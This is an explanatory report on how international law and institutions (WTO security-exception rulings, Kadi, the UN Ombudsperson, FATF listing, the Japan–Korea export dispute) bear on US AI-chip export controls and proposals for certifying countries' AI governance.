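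A new scheme will replace the 2012 one on 1 January 2027 and cover 65 developing countries for a decade, according to the European Commission's *New Generalised Scheme of Preferences approved for application in 2027* (2026). Under the text that the Council of the EU (2026) adopted, EU trade policy should comply with the Enabling Clause. EUbusiness' *EU adopts rules on trade preferences for developing countries* reports that the Commission will be able to propose withdrawing preferences if a country does not cooperate in taking back its nationals who are in the EU illegally. This new ground for withdrawal may be hard to reconcile with the clause, because it serves a need of the EU rather than a development need of the country. It may still be lawful, since the 2004 judges expressly left open when a rich country may withdraw preferences.

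### Why exports are different

Neither ruling directly governs a licence to export a chip, although GATT does cover exports. Article XI applies to bans and licences on both imports and exports, and the Article X duty to administer trade rules reasonably includes export rules.

The judges in *US–Shrimp* took their main test of fairness from the opening paragraph of Article XX, which binds a state only when it relies on that article. A government would probably defend chip controls under Article XXI, the security exception, which has no such paragraph. The duty in Article X to provide review is also limited to customs matters, and an export licence from BIS may not count as one. *EC–Tariff Preferences* is even less relevant, because the Enabling Clause concerns the tariffs that rich countries charge on imports from poorer ones, and GATT has no equivalent for what they agree to sell.

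A lawyer for an affected state could still use these cases by analogy. The United States already runs a classification system with site visits, written reasons and a route to reconsideration, so it can hardly argue that these procedures are unworkable in principle. The analogy is weaker where the facts are secret. Officials can tell a government that its trawlers lack turtle excluder devices without endangering an informant, but they may not be able to reveal how they know that a local company is smuggling chips.

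The United States has also rejected much of the authority of the judges who made these rulings. In 2020 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the Appellate Body of "persistent overreaching". By then the United States had blocked the appointment of new members for years, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals.

### Kadi and secret evidence

European judges dealt with secrecy in the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a committee of the United Nations (UN) Security Council put Kadi on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. All UN members had to freeze the assets of anyone on the list, and the EU did so by regulation. Kadi received neither the evidence nor any reasons for his listing.

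Kadi sued in the EU's courts. The EU argued that it had only carried out an order from the Security Council, which European judges could not review. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that it could review the EU's own regulation. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property. It gave the EU three months to correct the violations.

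The Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again. The case returned to the Court, which ruled in Kadi's favour in July 2013. It held that at least one of the stated reasons had to be specific, supported by evidence and sufficient to justify the listing. Some of the reasons against Kadi were specific, but the EU had produced no evidence for them.

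Under the 2013 judgment, the authorities could show secret material to the judges alone, and the judges would decide whether security required withholding it from the listed person. If it did, giving that person a summary might be enough. If the authorities showed the judges none of it, the judges would decide the case on the material they had. A government that lists people on the basis of intelligence can therefore defend its decision in court, but it can't win simply by invoking secrecy.

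Kadi was a person, and a country has no obvious claim to the same rights. Venezuela tested this by suing over a 2017 EU ban on selling it equipment that its government might use for repression or surveillance. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a foreign state could bring such a case. Two years later a lower EU court rejected Venezuela's claim that the EU should have heard it before imposing the ban. The court reasoned that the ban was a general rule, and that the right to be heard applies to individual decisions. The case is closer to chip controls than *Kadi* is, because it was about exports to a named country. It suggests that even in a legal system unusually open to such challenges, a country may be able to sue but have no right to a hearing before a rule is adopted.

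### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council set up its own form of review in December 2009, the year after the first *Kadi* judgment. An independent Ombudsperson examines requests to come off the list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaeda and, since 2015, Islamic State. A case has four stages:

1. The listed person applies directly and does not need a government's support.
2. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments and UN bodies.
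3. For about two months the Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the applicant, usually in an interview, and takes the answers.
4. The Ombudsperson reports to the Security Council's sanctions committee and recommends either keeping or removing the name.

The last stage became much stronger in 2011. Until then, a single member of the committee could keep a name on the list by objecting. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless the committee unanimously agrees to keep it. Any member can still ask to send the case to the full Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

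By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and refusing 31 (United Nations, 2024). The 70 percent success rate is surprisingly high for people whom governments had accused of links to terrorism. Kadi was one of those whose requests succeeded. The committee removed him in October 2012, nine months before he won his final court case.

The share of requests granted has fallen. An earlier United Nations report (2021) counted 65 requests granted and 23 refused, so the committee granted only 6 of the next 14. Fourteen is a small number of cases, and the people with the strongest claims may have applied early. The high overall rate covers only people who applied, so it is not evidence that most of the list was wrong.

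The Ombudsperson depends on governments at every stage. Governments decide how much intelligence to share. In one case a state said it would prevent the Ombudsperson from meeting an applicant in person, so the interview took place by video. The process also needs a working committee. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Security Council's sanctions committees were "functioning at a minimal level" in the first half of 2026 because its members could not agree on who should chair them.

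### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of about forty members that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, does list countries, though it began badly. In 2000 it published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative" countries and territories, but the member governments that had written the criteria applied them only to non-members. The FATF listed 23 countries and territories in all, and removed the last in 2006.

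The present system also covers members. FATF publishes 40 recommendations and a detailed method for grading countries on them. Experts from other countries visit the country being evaluated, grade it on set scales and discuss a draft report with its government. A country with enough poor grades enters a further review, and normally has a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it.

FATF keeps two lists. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, such as North Korea. The "grey list" is for countries that, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), have "committed to resolve swiftly the identified strategic deficiencies within agreed timeframes". A grey-listed country agrees an action plan, sends regular progress reports and, when it has largely completed the plan, receives a visit to confirm that the reforms are real. FATF's members then decide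 whether to remove it from the list.

Countries can get off FATF's list. In October 2025 FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025). In June 2026 it removed Algeria and Namibia and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to an update from the same department. A finance minister can see from the action plan what the country still has to do.

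The system works less well for countries that inspectors can't visit. In 2014 FATF found that Yemen and Syria had largely completed their plans, but war made the visits impossible. Both were still on the grey list in FATF's June 2026 statement. There is also no independent appeal. A government can argue with the evaluators and the members, but the members make the final decision.

Critics usually complain that FATF lists too many poor countries. These countries have fewer officials to write laws and train bank inspectors, so they score badly even if little dirty money passes through them. Meanwhile, a large financial centre can pass with serious gaps. In 2016 the United States received the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who really owns companies, and FATF did not list it. Foreign banks often respond to a listing with extra checks or stop dealing with the country's banks. In a 2021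 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

The complaint is partly right. FATF has listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, and its June 2026 list included Monaco. But that list also included Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. FATF accepted much of the criticism in October 2024, when it changed its rules on which countries to review. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It reviews the least developed countries only if it finds that they pose a significant risk, and gives them two years to improve instead of one.

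FATF's old criteria were public and clear, and it applied them fairly consistently, but they measured the quality of a country's institutions more than the danger it posed. The change corrected this fault. A chip rule that graded countries on their customs services could have the same fault.

### Global administrative law and its critics

In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), the legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart offered a theory that connects these cases. They argued that much of what international bodies do is administration, since these bodies set standards, grant approvals and put names on lists, much as national agencies do. Their theory also covered national agencies whose decisions affect foreigners, with *US–Shrimp* as one of their main examples.

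Inside a country, administrative law usually requires an agency with such power to publish its rules, hear the people affected, give reasons and accept review by a court. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart found similar duties appearing in global bodies, though these did not come from any single treaty or court. Judges imposed some of them, as in *US–Shrimp*, and governments and organisations adopted others under pressure or to win acceptance for their decisions. They described this development as early and patchy, not as a complete body of law.

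Whether the duty to give reasons and a hearing is law is disputed. Alexander Somek argued in 2009 that good administrative practice does not become law just because many organisations follow it. This matters for a country that wants to enforce its claim. The four shrimp exporters had a treaty and a tribunal, whereas Yemen has FATF's published procedure but no court where it could demand an inspection.

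Other critics accept the description but object to the result. Carol Harlow warned in 2006 that the principles come largely from Western legal systems and that procedures tend to favour those who can afford to use them. B. S. Chimni argued in 2005 that fair procedure can make unjust rules look legitimate, although weaker states can sometimes use it to resist. For example, a poor country may get a fair hearing under a standard that rich countries wrote for their own purposes. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart had already acknowledged part of this objection, that the new rules might strengthen the dominance of Western states.

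The Ombudsperson's record counts against the harsher version of Chimni's argument, since most applicants succeeded. The shrimp case gives it more support. The State Department still certifies countries under the 1999 guidelines, and in April 2026 it certified 36 countries and Hong Kong, according to the Federal Register (2026). India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand were not among them and could sell the United States only farmed shrimp. The notice does not list applicants, so it is unclear how many of the four had applied.

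Twelve countries qualified by having a turtle protection programme like the American one. Eight of them belonged to the Caribbean group that had received three years to adapt and extra technical help in the 1990s, so the early advantage may have outlasted the unfair procedure. But friendly relations with the United States do not fully explain the list. Russia, which is under an American arms embargo, is on it because its shrimp grounds are too cold for turtles.

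## The national security exception in trade disputes, 2019 to 2023

Suppose the United States let Malaysia buy only a fixed number of AI chips a year but set no limit for Germany. A US rule issued in January 2025 but never enforced would have set quotas like this. Malaysia could complain to the WTO and could easily show that the quota broke GATT's ordinary rules. The United States would then invoke the security exception in Article XXI, and the outcome would depend on how much of that exception judges may examine.

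### The rules a chip quota would break

Article XI:1 of GATT allows members to tax exports but not to limit them by quotas, licences or similar measures. WTO panels have treated a licence that officials may refuse at their discretion as a restriction, even if they usually grant it.

Two other articles deal with unequal treatment. Article I:1 requires a member that gives one country an advantage, including easier export procedures, to give it to all members. Article XIII:1 forbids a member to limit exports to one country unless it similarly limits exports of the same goods to every other country. Germany's unlimited access would count against the United States under both articles.

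Article X:1 requires members to publish their trade rules promptly, but not the reasons for them. A bare table of countries and quotas would probably satisfy it.

In *Potential Conflict between the WTO System and the Security Trade Control System*, the Japanese trade lawyer Tsuyoshi Kawase (2021) concludes that export controls, including those that Wassenaar members coordinate, inherently break Articles I, XI and XIII because they treat the same goods differently depending on the destination. Governments have tolerated this conflict for decades by relying on Article XXI and seldom suing one another.

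Before turning to Article XXI, the United States could argue that GATT governs only its restrictions on goods leaving US territory, and most advanced chips ship from Taiwan. Malaysia could answer that Article XI covers restrictions on exporting any product to another member, without specifying where the product ships from. No panel appears to have settled this.

### What Article XXI allows

Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers action under the UN Charter, such as sanctions ordered by the Security Council. Most disputes concern paragraph (b), which permits any action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action falls under one of three sub-paragraphs:

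- (i) It relates to fissionable materials, the kind used in reactors and bombs.
- (ii) It relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
- (iii) The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Lawyers disagree about how much of the exception the phrase "which it considers" covers. If it covers the sub-paragraphs, the exception is "self-judging", meaning that a government can declare an emergency and no panel can contradict it. If it covers only the word "necessary", a panel can decide for itself whether there was an emergency.

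### Russia and Ukraine

No WTO panel ruled on the national security exception until April 2019. In 2016 Russia had stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing the Ukraine-Russia border. They had to go through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and Russia banned some goods altogether. Ukraine complained to the WTO, and Russia replied that the events of 2014 were an emergency and that the panel had no power to examine the matter further.

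Russia would hardly describe the emergency. Its lawyers asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour had lost control of their shared border and had unrest near it. When the panel asked how closely this matched the facts, the lawyers cited one of Ukraine's own reports to the WTO, in which a paragraph mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

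In the WTO's *Russia* (2019), usually called *Russia–Traffic in Transit*, the panel held that it could review the case. It reasoned that the three sub-paragraphs exist to limit a government's discretion, and would limit nothing if the same government decided whether they applied. It divided the decisions as follows:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does the measure fall under one of the three sub-paragraphs? | The panel, on the facts |
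| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith |
| Could the measure plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, which asks for only a minimum of plausibility |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state alone |

The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels do not qualify unless they give rise to defence or public order interests.

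Good faith means that a government cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as security. It must also state its security interest clearly enough to show that it is real, and the further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain. Russia had explained very little, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was so close to war. The panel then considered only whether the measures were so remote from the emergency that a security purpose was implausible. It found that they were not, and Russia won the case.

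The panel also looked at the drafting of the exception in 1947. An American delegate said then that a looser text "would permit anything under the sun" and that countries might use it for measures with a commercial purpose, which supports the panel's reading. The same delegate also said that nobody could claim an action under the exception violated the charter, though a member harmed by it should be able to seek some kind of redress. This gives some support to the modern American reading.

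In June 2020 a second panel applied the same approach to an almost identical exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. The case concerned Saudi Arabia, which had cut relations with Qatar in 2017. The panel accepted that the break in relations was an emergency and that it could explain why Saudi Arabia had kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible link between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel copying the broadcaster's programmes. So a government can fail the plausibility test, though Kawase doubts that such low requirements will prevent much abuse.

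### The rulings against the United States

In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and won on 9 December 2022. The same three panellists heard all four cases, as Raja reported in *Trade* (2022), so the rulings are closer to a single opinion than to four independent ones.

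The Chinese case was partly about country classification. The United States had exempted Australian, Argentine, Brazilian and South Korean steel and aluminium from the tariffs. The WTO panel (2022) found that these exemptions broke Article I:1 because China and other members had not received the same advantage.

The United States had pointed to worldwide overproduction of steel, but the panel did not accept that this was an emergency in international relations. According to Kobayashi's *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a Japanese commentary on the ruling, the panel required a situation at least comparable in gravity to war, which is a higher bar than "heightened tension".

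China had also complained about how American officials handled tariff exemptions for particular products. The panel declined to rule on this because it had already found the tariffs unlawful. A country that challenges its classification could likewise win its main argument without getting a ruling on whether the procedure was fair.

On 21 December 2022, a different panel ruled on an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. It accepted that the United States and others were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but it did not accept that relations had reached a "breakdown or near-breakdown".

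### The American answer

The United States has never accepted that panels can review a member's use of the security exception. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, from the Norwegian steel case, argues that the words about war and emergency describe the action a member takes, and that the member judges for itself whether the whole description fits. IELP Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) recounts that US lawyers also told the panel "essential security" included "commercial or trade relations", a definition that seems to cover almost any tariff.

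The American ambassador to the WTO made a better argument in January 2023 (USTR, *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO*, 2023). If a government may act only once relations have broken down, it can't use trade measures to prevent the breakdown. Chip controls are preventive in this sense, since they are meant to keep a rival from gaining a military capability it does not yet have.

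The ambassador also said that countries hurt by security measures already have a remedy, the "non-violation" complaint, in which a member argues that a lawful measure has deprived it of benefits it could reasonably expect from the agreement. If the member wins, the other side owes an adjustment such as compensation but may keep the measure.

A non-violation complaint would probably do little for a chip buyer. These cases usually concern an importing country that promised a lower tariff and then undermined the promise in some other way. Malaysia, for example, would have to show that the United States had promised something about selling it chips, and GATT members rarely make promises about exports.

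The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to the Appellate Body, which still lacked the members to hear appeals. WTO members adopt panel reports almost automatically, but they cannot do so while an appeal is pending. Once a report is adopted, the losing country must comply, and if it does not, the winner can get permission to retaliate. The law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* concluded that the appeals put the disputes "on hold indefinitely" and that the United States would not have to change its tariffs.

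Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". At the end of 2022, appeals in 25 disputes were pending, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). The United States appealed another ruling this way in February 2026, in a case China had brought against its clean-energy tax credits, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026).

Dozens of WTO members, including Brazil and Singapore but not the United States, have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, because the WTO's Appellate Body can no longer hear cases. Brazil also passed a law in 2022 that lets it retaliate if the other side in a dispute blocks a ruling by appealing to that body. A country that depends on American chips would have to consider carefully whether to use such a law.

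### Japan, South Korea and the white list

The closest precedent for a dispute over chip access involved the materials used to make chips. Japan kept a "white list" of countries whose export controls it trusted, and South Korea was on it. An exporter with a general bulk licence could ship controlled goods to a listed country repeatedly, without applying each time. On 1 July 2019 Japan announced two changes:

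- From 4 July, Japanese firms needed an individual licence to send South Korea hydrogen fluoride, photoresists or fluorinated polyimide. Manufacturers use the first two to etch and pattern chips and the third in flexible displays.
- In August, Japan took South Korea off the white list. Exporters lost the simplest bulk licence and came under "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence even for goods on no control list if a buyer might put them to military use.

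Japan's trade ministry, METI, gave two reasons. It said that South Korean officials had stopped discussing export controls with it, and that "inappropriate incidents" had occurred. It would not describe the incidents, saying that they concerned individual companies.

CISTEC, a Japanese non-governmental body that specialises in export controls, defended the changes in *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) and tried to work out what the incidents were. South Korea had detected 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods by its own companies. Korean chipmakers had also sent about 4,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to China in 2018, much of it apparently to their own factories there. South Korea had permitted these shipments, but CISTEC argued that Japan had not. Hydrogen fluoride can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin, so the concern was not absurd. But South Korea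 had to answer an accusation whose details outsiders were still guessing at four months later.

South Korea saw the changes as retaliation. In 2018 its Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labour during the war. Kawase notes that Japan's prime minister, chief cabinet secretary and trade minister all mentioned the forced-labour dispute when explaining why Japan no longer trusted South Korea.

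On 11 September 2019 South Korea complained to the WTO, and a week later it took Japan off its own white list. The complaint covered only the licences for the three materials. South Korea never challenged its removal from Japan's white list, so even this dispute could not have produced a ruling on whether one country may downgrade another.

South Korea suspended the case while the two governments talked, and revived it in June 2020. According to Asia Economy's *Korea, Japan Resume WTO Litigation Procedure*, South Korea said it had by then met all of Japan's stated concerns by resuming the talks, tightening its catch-all controls on conventional weapons and giving its export-control office more staff. Japan kept the restrictions. The United States, an ally of both countries, backed Japan and said that the WTO could not review Japan's security claim (Monicken, *U.S. says WTO cannot review Japan's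 use of national security exception*, 2020).

WTO members set up a panel on 29 July 2020, according to Kim's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*, but it never issued a ruling. Kawase expected the case to depend on sub-paragraph (ii), about military supplies, which no panel had interpreted. Japan would have had to explain why it had picked those three materials and refused South Korea's request for talks after the change. The politicians' remarks would have counted against Japan, because using a security exception for some other purpose breaches good faith.

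The dispute ended for political reasons. In March 2023 South Korea proposed that its own companies compensate the forced labourers. The same day, the two governments announced that they would discuss restoring the old export rules and that South Korea would halt the WTO case, according to Inquirer's *S.Korea to halt WTO dispute process while discussing Japan's export curbs*. After three days of talks, Japan eased the licences on 16 March. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) attributed this to improvements in South Korea's controls and recorded that South Korea would withdraw its complaint. A week later South Korea took the first step towards restoring Japan to its own list (The Korea Times, 2023).

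Japan took a few months longer to restore South Korea to the white list. Officials met over several days in April, and Japan concluded that South Korea's controls were as effective as its own. METI published this finding and invited comments in its *Call for Public Comments on the Bill for the Cabinet Order* (2023). METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2023) then returned South Korea to the list from 21 July 2023, almost exactly four years after the first restrictions.

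METI may have been sincere about the improvements, and it could hardly check them without talking to South Korean officials. But South Korea had claimed most of them in 2020, and Japan did not act until the two governments had a way to resolve the forced-labour dispute. If South Korea could not get back on the list by improving its controls alone, Japan's decision depended on more than its published reason.

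The restrictions did less damage than South Korea had feared. Japan approved the first licences for photoresists in 30 to 40 days, and in October 2019 South Korea's trade ministry said it knew of no actual damage to production. South Korea could also retaliate in kind, whereas a country waiting for AI chips usually has nothing comparable to withhold from the United States.

In 2021, while the case was still before the WTO, Kawase urged the two governments to settle it through talks. Kawase called it a "wrong case", the trade scholar Robert Hudec's term for a dispute that judges cannot settle well. A strict ruling would look like interference in national defence, while a lenient one would help any government that wanted to use export controls as a weapon, including China's. This is a good reason for a trade court to be cautious, but it offers little to a country restricted by export controls,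 since the talks Kawase recommends took four years even between two fairly equal states.

### China's complaint

China brought the only direct challenge to the chip controls, on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists China's GATT claims under Articles I:1, X:1, X:3 and XI:1, which cover unequal treatment, publication and fair administration as well as the restrictions themselves. China also brought claims under the WTO agreements on investment, intellectual property and services.

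A WTO case begins with consultations, and this one seems to have stopped there. Taiwan and Russia asked to join the talks. In February 2023 the United States replied to Taiwan while reserving its position that the WTO cannot review national security issues. In January 2026 USTR still listed the case as pending, with no panel and no entry after February 2023. China has not explained why the case has not advanced. One possible reason, based on the steel cases, is that China could win without getting a ruling that the United States had to obey.

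A country in the middle tier of the American system, such as Malaysia or Brazil, could file the same kind of complaint and could probably get a panel to rule on it, but the United States could keep the ruling from taking effect. Kumar's claim in Völkerrechtsblog that such a country has no international forum in which to contest its classification is therefore slightly too strong.

### How a panel might judge the quota

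If Malaysia challenged its hypothetical quota before a panel, sub-paragraph (i) would not apply, because chips are not fissionable material. The United States would have to rely on sub-paragraph (ii) or (iii).

It could argue under sub-paragraph (iii) that its relations with China, especially over Taiwan, are a "heightened tension or crisis". The emergency would not have to involve Malaysia, because the text does not require the restricted country to be a party to it. The quota would keep chips from reaching China through Malaysian companies.

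Malaysia would reply that rivalry over AI is a long political and economic contest, which the Russia panel said was not enough to count as an emergency, and that the steel panel required something comparable to war. It could add that the United States has considered sales of H200 chips to China case by case since January 2026, and that if China may buy some advanced chips, an emergency with China is a weak reason for rationing them in Malaysia. The United States could answer that it still withholds its best chips from China and fears that those chips would get there through Malaysia. Under the existing rulings, Malaysia has the stronger argument unless US relations with China become much worse.

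Sub-paragraph (ii) is more promising for the United States. It covers goods that supply a military "indirectly", and a smuggled chip could end up training a model for the Chinese armed forces. But the Russia panel said that "relating to" requires a close and genuine connection between the measure and its aim, and a quota covers every chip, including those a Malaysian bank buys to detect fraud. The United States could respond that nobody can tell at the time of sale how a chip will be used two years later, so limiting the total is the only reliable way to limit how many are diverted. A licence that depended on the buyer and the intended use would fit the wording better than a flat national limit. Since no panel has interpreted this sub-paragraph, either side could win.

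If the United States showed that its measure fell within one of the sub-paragraphs of Article XXI(b), it would probably win the rest of the case, because keeping military technology from a rival is clearly an essential security interest. Malaysia's best chance would be to show bad faith, for example with evidence that US officials had offered a larger quota in return for lower tariffs on American cars. It could also ask why a country with a worse smuggling record faced no quota. The United States could answer more easily if it had applied a published test consistently, though Article XXI doesn't require one.

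The panel would not ask whether a smaller restriction would have worked, because necessity is for the state to judge. It also would not ask whether Malaysia had received reasons or a hearing. *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, an article in the *World Trade Review*, makes the general point that Article XXI covers when a state may act, not how. Malaysia therefore could not rely on the fair-procedure duties from *US–Shrimp*. Article XXI(a) might also let the United States keep its evidence on smuggling secret, and no panel has explicitly settled how much information a government can withhold and still prove its case.

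### Committees instead of courts

Some trade specialists have concluded that litigation is the wrong way to handle national security disputes and have looked for milder forms of review. In 2020 Simon Lester and Inu Manak proposed a WTO committee on national security, where governments would report their security measures and discuss them with the countries affected. The WTO already has similar committees for food safety and technical standards, and members often settle complaints there without suing. In 2019 Lester and Huan Zhu had proposed "rebalancing", which would let a state keep a trade restriction it imposed for security reasons if it compensated the countries it hurt or let them withdraw trade benefits of similar value.

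In 1982, GATT members decided that governments should inform one another, as fully as possible, of measures taken under Article XXI. Governments have often ignored this decision. In its case against Russia, Ukraine pointed out that Russia had notified none of the transit restrictions.

For chips, a committee could make the United States explain in front of other members why it had put Malaysia and Germany in different groups. That would be a modest gain in public reasons and perhaps in participation. The committee could not change a decision or require anyone to reconsider it, so this would not be review in Kumar's sense. Rebalancing is a poor remedy for chip buyers, for much the same reason that non-violation complaints are. Malaysia could raise tariffs on American goods, but it would still lack the chips and would have antagonized its supplier.

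There is little sign that governments took up the committee idea in 2025 or 2026. The United States said in 2023 that it would seek an "authoritative interpretation" of Article XXI, a formal reading by the members that would bind later panels. Three-quarters of WTO members must approve such an interpretation, and many have argued that panels can review security claims. In a December 2025 paper on WTO reform, the United States again maintained that each member judges its own essential security. Members were still discussing how to repair dispute settlement in May 2026, when the new chair of the Dispute Settlement Body made a statement on advancing the reform talks, according to the WTO's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures* (2026).

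## Chip controls and the first plans for shared access rules, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the United States imposed chip controls that applied only to China, which challenged them at the WTO that December. In 2023 the United States extended the controls to dozens of other countries. In the same period, researchers published the first plans for tying chip access to standards that many governments would share.

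### From one country to dozens

BIS announced the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. It also restricted supplies to Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and limited the help Americans could give those factories. BIS said advanced AI chips could help China plan military operations, design weapons and track its citizens, as the *American Journal of International Law* reported in *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023).

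Under the original threshold, a chip needed a licence if it both reached a processing performance of 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as its controlled A100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition, so the A800 needed a licence too.

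The October 2023 revision also added countries. Chips now needed a licence for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of friendlier countries. Vietnam came under the rule through D:1, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates through D:4. Chips for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country needed a licence almost wherever they were sent. *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that BIS wanted to stop such companies from training AI models on servers in other countries. According to Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023), BIS said it added the countries because it feared that buyers would use them to get around the controls on China.

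BIS had drawn up these groups for other purposes. The United Arab Emirates needed licences for AI chips because it was on a missile-related list, and BIS published no standard it could meet to become exempt. For chipmaking equipment, BIS used the arms-embargo list, which extended the controls to 21 countries besides China, including Cyprus, an EU member. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* names all 21.

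Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at the time that the department did not want to be "more restrictive than necessary", Export Compliance Daily reported. The principle was sensible, but a country on one of the lists had no procedure for arguing that its restrictions were stricter than necessary.

### Why Wassenaar could not act

The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, was the obvious place to agree on shared controls, but any change to its lists needs the consent of every member, including Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than thirty partners cut off much of Russia's supply of technology. Russia then had a strong reason to veto new entries, since the other members would use them against it. The founding rules provide no way to expel a member. The group kept meeting and made small changes to its lists, but it could not agree on controls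 for the newest chips and the machines that make them.

The Wassenaar Arrangement would have been poorly suited to the American policy even in peacetime. Each member makes its own licensing decisions, so adding AI chips to its shared control list would not have obliged any member to refuse a Chinese buyer.

The United States imposed its October 2022 controls alone. Months of lobbying had failed to persuade its allies to join, according to The Diplomat (2023), and the Dutch remained sceptical of the broader American controls, though they mostly cooperated on the most advanced lithography machines. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment, but they never published its terms.

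Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had already kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines from China, followed in September with controls on some of the company's deep-ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older.

Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rule. Japan offered simpler licences for 42 friendly destinations and required individual ones for everyone else. The Netherlands required a licence for every destination outside the EU, including the United States, and left the decision to officials. The Dutch rule looks more even-handed than the American one, but outsiders can learn less from it because officials sort the countries when they handle applications. A buyer may discover its country's position only when officials refuse it a licence.

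In September 2024 BIS came closer to a public test when it created a licence exception for quantum computers and certain items used in making advanced chips. A country could receive an item without a licence once it had adopted controls on that item equivalent to the American ones, so governments knew what they had to enact. BIS posted a list of the countries that qualified, but it alone judged whether a country's controls were equivalent, and the exception did not cover AI chips.

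### Certifying countries

A more ambitious plan came from the Oxford political scientist Robert Trager and eleven co-authors. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. They were mainly concerned with "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems capable enough to threaten public safety, and they left military AI out. If Brazil wanted a certificate, the process would run roughly as follows:

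1. **Standards.** The IAIO writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies. It could, for example, require every country to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. **National law.** Brazil puts the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator to apply them to firms in Brazil.
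3. **Audit.** The IAIO checks whether Brazil's law matches the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it. If Brazil cannot afford a technical regulator, it can ask the IAIO to monitor the firms, but it must still punish violations itself.
4. **Trade.** If Brazil fails, certified countries refuse to import its AI products, along with other goods that had such AI in their supply chains. They can also refuse to sell it chips.
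5. **Return.** Brazil corrects the faults and the IAIO certifies it.

The last step is the least developed. Trager and colleagues say more about the help a country might get if it fails to meet the standards than about how it would be readmitted. Their model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits how well governments oversee their airlines. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train its officials.

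Sanctions are often weak because each government usually hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing an offender. The stronger version of the plan addresses this by requiring a country to write the trade bans into its own law to get a certificate. A country that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour would then risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, the others would have less to lose by leaving too.

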